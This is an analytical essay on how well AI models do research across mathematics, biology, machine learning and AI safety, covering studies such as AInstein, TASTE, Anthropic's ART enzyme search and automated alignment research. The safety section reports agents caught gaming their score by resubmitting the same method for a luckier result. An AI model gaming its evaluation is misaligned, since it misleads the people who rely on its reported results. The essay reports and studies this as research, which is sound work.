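Number theory provides the best evidence that depth of specialist knowledge matters less than one might expect. The unit distance proof relied on a specialised method from a distant field, but the material was all in print, and a proof is supposed to contain everything a trained reader needs to follow it. The articles on the Canadian laser, by contrast, didn't give even trained readers enough information to build one.

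Lean, a rarely used programming language, is a second example. Models now write Lean proofs tens of thousands of lines long, even though there is far less public Lean code than Python code. This is probably in large part because Lean's checker reports each mistake. A model can make up for scarce training data if it can find out immediately that it is wrong.

The view that recorded, checkable knowledge matters more than depth fits the successes well but the failures less well. Most of Bloom's 68 conjectures remained open after all of Adamczewski and Bloom's attempts, even though the conjectures had Lean statements and the models had a large collection of papers to search. Good records and a checker evidently don't guarantee a solution, and some of the conjectures may need ideas that nobody has had.

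*CritPt* fits this view less well, because people have already solved all its problems, most of the background is presumably in print, and a program can grade the answers. But the program checks only the final answer, and a model partway through a derivation has nothing like Lean to detect a wrong step.

An experiment could test whether that is the real difficulty by giving models the right papers and a tool that reliably checks each intermediate result. If they still failed most of the *CritPt* problems, depth would matter more than the successes in number theory suggest. The same conclusion would follow in mathematics if success rates fell steadily as proofs needed more prerequisites, even when Mathlib already contained all of them.

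The view could also be wrong about unwritten knowledge. A fair test would be to give a model only the articles the laser builders had in the early 1970s and see whether a laboratory could build a working laser from its instructions. The model's training data would have to exclude Collins's explanation of the short wire.

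## Does the success in mathematics carry over to fields without proofs?

To test a model's instructions for building a laser, somebody has to build the laser. Most fields outside mathematics need tests like this, which can take weeks or months, and experts may disagree about whether the result is good or the question was worth asking.

This makes it much harder to make many attempts and keep those that pass a check, an approach that has worked so well for proofs. The fish oil trial lasted twelve weeks. The automatic ranking put fish oil 1,025th, so a laboratory working down the list one such trial at a time would have needed more than 230 years to reach it.

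### Choosing which experiment to run

If a laboratory can afford only a few tests, it matters a great deal which ones it runs. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Large Discovery Models*, point out that a language model can propose plausible candidates but is unreliable at judging which are worth testing, especially when they differ from anything in its training data. They therefore combine it with a statistical model fitted to the experiments done so far. For each candidate x, the statistical model gives a predicted result μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to test the candidate with the highest value of

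μ(x) + cσ(x),

where c sets how much weight to give to uncertainty. Suppose one candidate has a predicted score of 0.70 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.60 with an uncertainty of 0.20. If c is 1, the totals are 0.75 and 0.80, so the laboratory tests the second. It will probably do worse, but it has a better chance of doing very well, and the test will teach the system more.

After each experiment, the statistical model updates its predictions, and the language model uses them to propose new candidates. In one comparison, each experiment was a training run for a small neural network. The combined system reduced the network's error in predicting text about 2.4 times as much as a language model that only reflected on its earlier results.

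The method still needs a score that it can try to improve. Yu and colleagues note that it doesn't cover discoveries for which nobody can yet specify the goal or how to measure it.

### A repeating pattern in viral DNA

The best-known test case in biology is a search Anthropic announced in September 2026. About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours looking through DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biologists already use reverse transcriptases in genetic engineering.

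Biologists usually search such databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that these programs miss unusual features that nobody thought to include. An expert reading the sequences might notice them, but there are far too many sequences to read. The agents worked for about 20,000 hours in total, which is ten years of full-time work for one person.

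According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20. One of these systems, which Anthropic named ART, comes from unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. It consists of a reverse transcriptase that earlier studies had identified, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long. The session records show that Claude found the system by reading the DNA directly and noticing the repeats.

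The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. In CRISPR, the DNA between the repeats contains short sequences that guide an enzyme to the DNA it cuts. People in Anthropic's laboratory found that when a virus carrying ART infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the row of repeats produces distinct short pieces of RNA. The repeats therefore probably have a function, but Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated in late October, still lists it as unknown. No experiment has shown that ART can edit genes.

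Many biologists objected to calling this a discovery. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises a widely shared post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR partly supports them. Researchers described its repeats in 1987, but it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that they help bacteria resist viruses. However, researchers had to notice the repeats before they could study their function.

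### How close was the finding to human work?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, had kept drafts of a dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He says his unpublished work describes the same pattern in the same viruses, and told CNN that it is "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times also reports, in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

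Mestre wondered whether Anthropic had learned from these conversations, which the company denies. He doesn't accuse it of taking his work deliberately and says he can't show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more human direction and existing knowledge than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic says that people's only contributions were the initial prompt and the later laboratory work. But Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists, and that even an initial prompt can reflect a lot of expertise. Outsiders can't yet compare the two projects because Mestre's work is unpublished.

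On any of these accounts, the finding was close to human work. If Mestre and the agents found the pattern independently, specialists in these enzymes could already see it on their own. If the agents had help from experts or from unpublished research, they had even less left to work out. The ideas were also familiar, since biologists already knew the enzyme and had learned from CRISPR to take an interest in repeats near an enzyme.

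The case also shows that judging novelty by searching the literature can fail, since even a perfect search of every published paper would have missed Mestre's drafts.

The agents' contribution was to examine far more DNA than a person could. The repeats were already in the databases, much as both halves of the fish oil argument were already in the medical literature. But the databases don't record what a system does inside a living cell, so somebody will probably have to change or remove parts of ART to find out what it does.

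### Proteins that passed a laboratory test

Models have done better in biology when the goal is clear from the start. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which two Claude models designed binders, proteins that stick to a chosen target. Finding a binder is an early step in developing many drugs and has typically taken a specialist weeks or months for each target.

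Claude designed working protein binders for 14 of 15 targets. Depending on the set-up, 22% to 35% of its designs bound, compared with 10% to 15% in a typical project. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs.

eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* gives a more striking figure for a protein called RBX1. Forty percent of one model's designs for it worked, against 3.7% of the designs that people had entered in an earlier competition. That comparison probably flatters the model. RBX1 was one of its better targets, and the people who enter a competition may differ a lot in skill.

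A higher success rate is especially valuable when each test is expensive. At a 3.7% success rate, a laboratory has to test about 80 designs for a 95% chance of finding at least one that binds, if they succeed or fail independently. At 40%, it has to test only six. The model's better guesses reduce the number of tests, but the laboratory still has to verify which designs bind.

Designing these binders is a familiar kind of problem, though the molecules may be new. The target is known, other people have designed binders before, and a standard test shows whether the protein sticks to the target. Nobody has a similar test for whether a pattern in viral DNA is important.

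Some of the obstacles in these fields are also easier to remove than they look. Anthropic describes a project on diagnosing rare diseases in which Claude's approach differed a lot from a clinician's. The team interviewed an expert, wrote down their tacit know-how as steps, and gave the steps to Claude, which then did well.

### Research solutions that nobody tried out

Machine learning falls between mathematics and biology in how easily ideas can be tested. Researchers can test an idea by running a program, but a run may take days and cost a lot, and a good result on one task may not carry over to another. Studies of AI-generated research ideas therefore often skip this test and rely on a person's or another model's rating of how good an idea looks.

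Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *AInstein*. They took 1,214 papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025 and had a language model rewrite each abstract as a problem statement without the solution. Another model then proposed a solution using only the knowledge in its weights. Critic models, which were sometimes copies of the same model, could send the proposal back for revision.

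A judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, scored the proposals for feasibility and for whether they solved the problem. Successful proposals scored at least four out of five on both. Of the best solver's proposals, 70% to 74% succeeded, but only 17% to 19% matched the published solution. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the model was solving problems and not just remembering papers.

The low rate of matches is decent evidence against simple recall, but little evidence about whether the other proposals were good. A proposal that differs from the published solution could be a valid alternative or a plausible idea that would fail, and nobody implemented the proposals to check. If only 20 of 100 proposals would work, and a judge accepted those 20 along with 54 of the others, the reported success rate would be 74%, the same as if all 74 accepted proposals worked.

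The choice of judge also made a big difference. GPT-OSS-120B was judging its own proposals in the best results, so Mishra and colleagues repeated the evaluation with a different model, Qwen3-235B:

| Model that wrote the proposals | Success according to GPT-OSS-120B | Success according to Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74% | 84% |
| Qwen-235B | 44% | 67% |
| Mistral-24B | 35% | 51% |

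The second judge produced the same ranking and rated GPT-OSS-120B even higher, so favouritism doesn't explain its lead. But the share of problems that Qwen-235B "solved" rose from less than half to two-thirds without any change in its proposals. The table is therefore good evidence of which model writes more convincing proposals, but not of how many of them would work.

Results in mathematics give reason to be cautious about trusting a model's judgement. In Feng and colleagues' Erdős study, experts graded answers that had all passed an AI filter and found only 6.5% meaningfully correct. *AInstein* has no similar step where people check which of the accepted solutions are wrong.

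### What twenty experts thought

Mishra and colleagues also ran a study with 20 machine-learning researchers. Each researcher saw two solutions to each of eight problems, without knowing where the solutions came from, and chose the better one on feasibility, originality and whether it solved the problem. Most comparisons were between a model's proposal and the published solution. The problems came from papers submitted to the 2026 conference, after the models' training had ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers.

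Excluding ties, the experts judged the model's solution better at solving the problem 73.5% of the time and more original 65% of the time, but they saw no clear difference in feasibility. These judgments are better evidence than the automatic scores because they rule out recall and don't depend on a model's opinion.

But the specialists often disagreed with one another. On problems that several of them judged, two specialists made the same choice 63.5% of the time, compared with about 52% expected by chance. This corresponds to a kappa of 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was lowest, with a kappa of 0.16, on whether a solution solved the problem, the question on which the models had their biggest lead.

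The comparison may also have favoured the models. They wrote each proposal to fit the problem statement and revised it until a critic accepted it, whereas the published solutions came from research on the original problem, and the experts saw only a short description of each. Researchers had also tested the published methods in experiments, which usually force them to drop some of their more attractive ideas. Testing a sample of both kinds of solution in experiments would resolve much of this uncertainty.

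Mishra and colleagues conclude that people will have to supply connections between fields, because the models they tested missed one. A paper had made AI agents faster by borrowing a technique from computer processors, which guess what they will have to do next and start on it early. Two modest open models given the same problem suggested more ordinary improvements, such as storing results for reuse. The conclusion looks out of date as a general claim, because a stronger model has since disproved the unit distance conjecture with tools from a distant part of number theory.

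### Safety research with a score

Some problems in AI safety research have a quick test for proposed solutions and others have none, so the field allows a more direct comparison. It aims partly to stop models from behaving in ways their developers don't want, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever a user believes. Public benchmarks already measure many of these failures.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten such failures. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed ways to train a small open model and tested them. Each attempt used about 30 minutes of training on a single chip. The agents saw one another's results and worked for up to 48 hours.

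The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, for example, the method has achieved half the possible improvement. For each failure, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

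The agents made progress on all ten failures. The top method for each one also improved the model's behaviour on another benchmark that the agents had not seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results make it unlikely that the agents had only learned to exploit the original tests. A monitor caught agents breaking the rules in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, for instance by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

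28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing an idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of about six hours.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was far from equal. The people submitted an idea once and couldn't improve it after seeing how it did, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods. The highest of 150 noisy scores will partly reflect luck. The scoring was also hard on untested ideas, because an idea that greatly improved two benchmarks but not a third got zero. On three of the seven failures, no acceptable human idea scored above zero. The study shows that agents with a quick, reliable score can outdo good researchers who can't use it, but it doesn't show that agents have better ideas.

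### Safety research without one

Models do much worse at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which one in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human.

In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE…*, 2026). Two models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had resolved several of Bloom's Erdős conjectures, so great skill at proofs evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement about proposals.

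With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will score between about 40% and 60% on most runs, so even the original 60% is only weak evidence of skill. The newer models may not be worse than the older ones, but they show no sign of having caught up with people.

This matters less when there is a quick test. Suppose a laboratory chooses one of 16 proposals through a knockout tournament, in which the better proposal wins each comparison with a fixed probability. The best proposal has to win four comparisons to be chosen. If it wins each one with a probability of 60%, it is chosen 13% of the time. At 77%, it is chosen 35% of the time, compared with 6% if the laboratory picks at random. The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues could have skipped such a tournament, because each method took 30 minutes to train and one agent could have tried all 16 in eight hours.

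For many safety proposals, no such test exists. One aim of the field is to supervise models on tasks that people can't reliably judge, so a person can't tell from the results whether a proposed method worked. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research on such problems could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor agents notice. Developers might then trust an unsafe system, even if the agents doing the research weren't trying to mislead them.

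*TASTE* has a similar difficulty because its only standard is what experts prefer. If a model disagrees with them about which of two proposals is better, the experts may be wrong. Finding out might take years of research on both proposals, and even then the less successful one might have done better with a different team.

### Choosing the question

Mathematicians also have to make choices that no proof checker can assess. Daniel Litt thinks finding the right statement is often harder than proving it. Lean can confirm that a statement is true, but new true statements are easy to produce. For example, anyone can multiply two random 50-digit numbers and get a result that is new but useless. A good conjecture has to be plausible, hard enough to need new work, and connected to other things people want to know.

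Most evidence on whether models can choose good questions is opinions about their proposals. Mishra and colleagues cite a blind study that Si and colleagues ran with more than 100 researchers in language technology. The models' ideas got higher ratings than the experts' ideas for novelty, but slightly lower ratings for feasibility. Yu and colleagues add that such proposals tend to lack variety, which matters if a laboratory wants several different approaches to a problem.

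Another test is to have a system turn its own idea into a finished paper. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) describes The AI Scientist, which devises a machine-learning study, runs the experiments and writes up the results. Its developers submitted some of its papers to a conference workshop with the organisers' consent, and one scored above the average needed for acceptance. Workshops have a lower standard for acceptance than the main conference, and reviewers can judge whether a study is sound and interesting more easily than whether anyone will build on it.

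The agents had a more limited choice in the search for reverse transcriptases. People picked the family of enzymes, but the agents decided which of 3,500 candidates deserved a report. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, called one of their picks, ART, "genuinely intriguing". This suggests some taste, but one success among 20 reports doesn't show how good the other 19 were or what the agents passed over.

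Chen and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human and AI choices of direction. They started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose the starting point in another 30. The human ideas didn't lead to better results. But agents in both groups had read the same survey of the literature, so they all had many human ideas to draw on. People had also chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks, so the agents decided how to raise a score, not which problem deserved attention.
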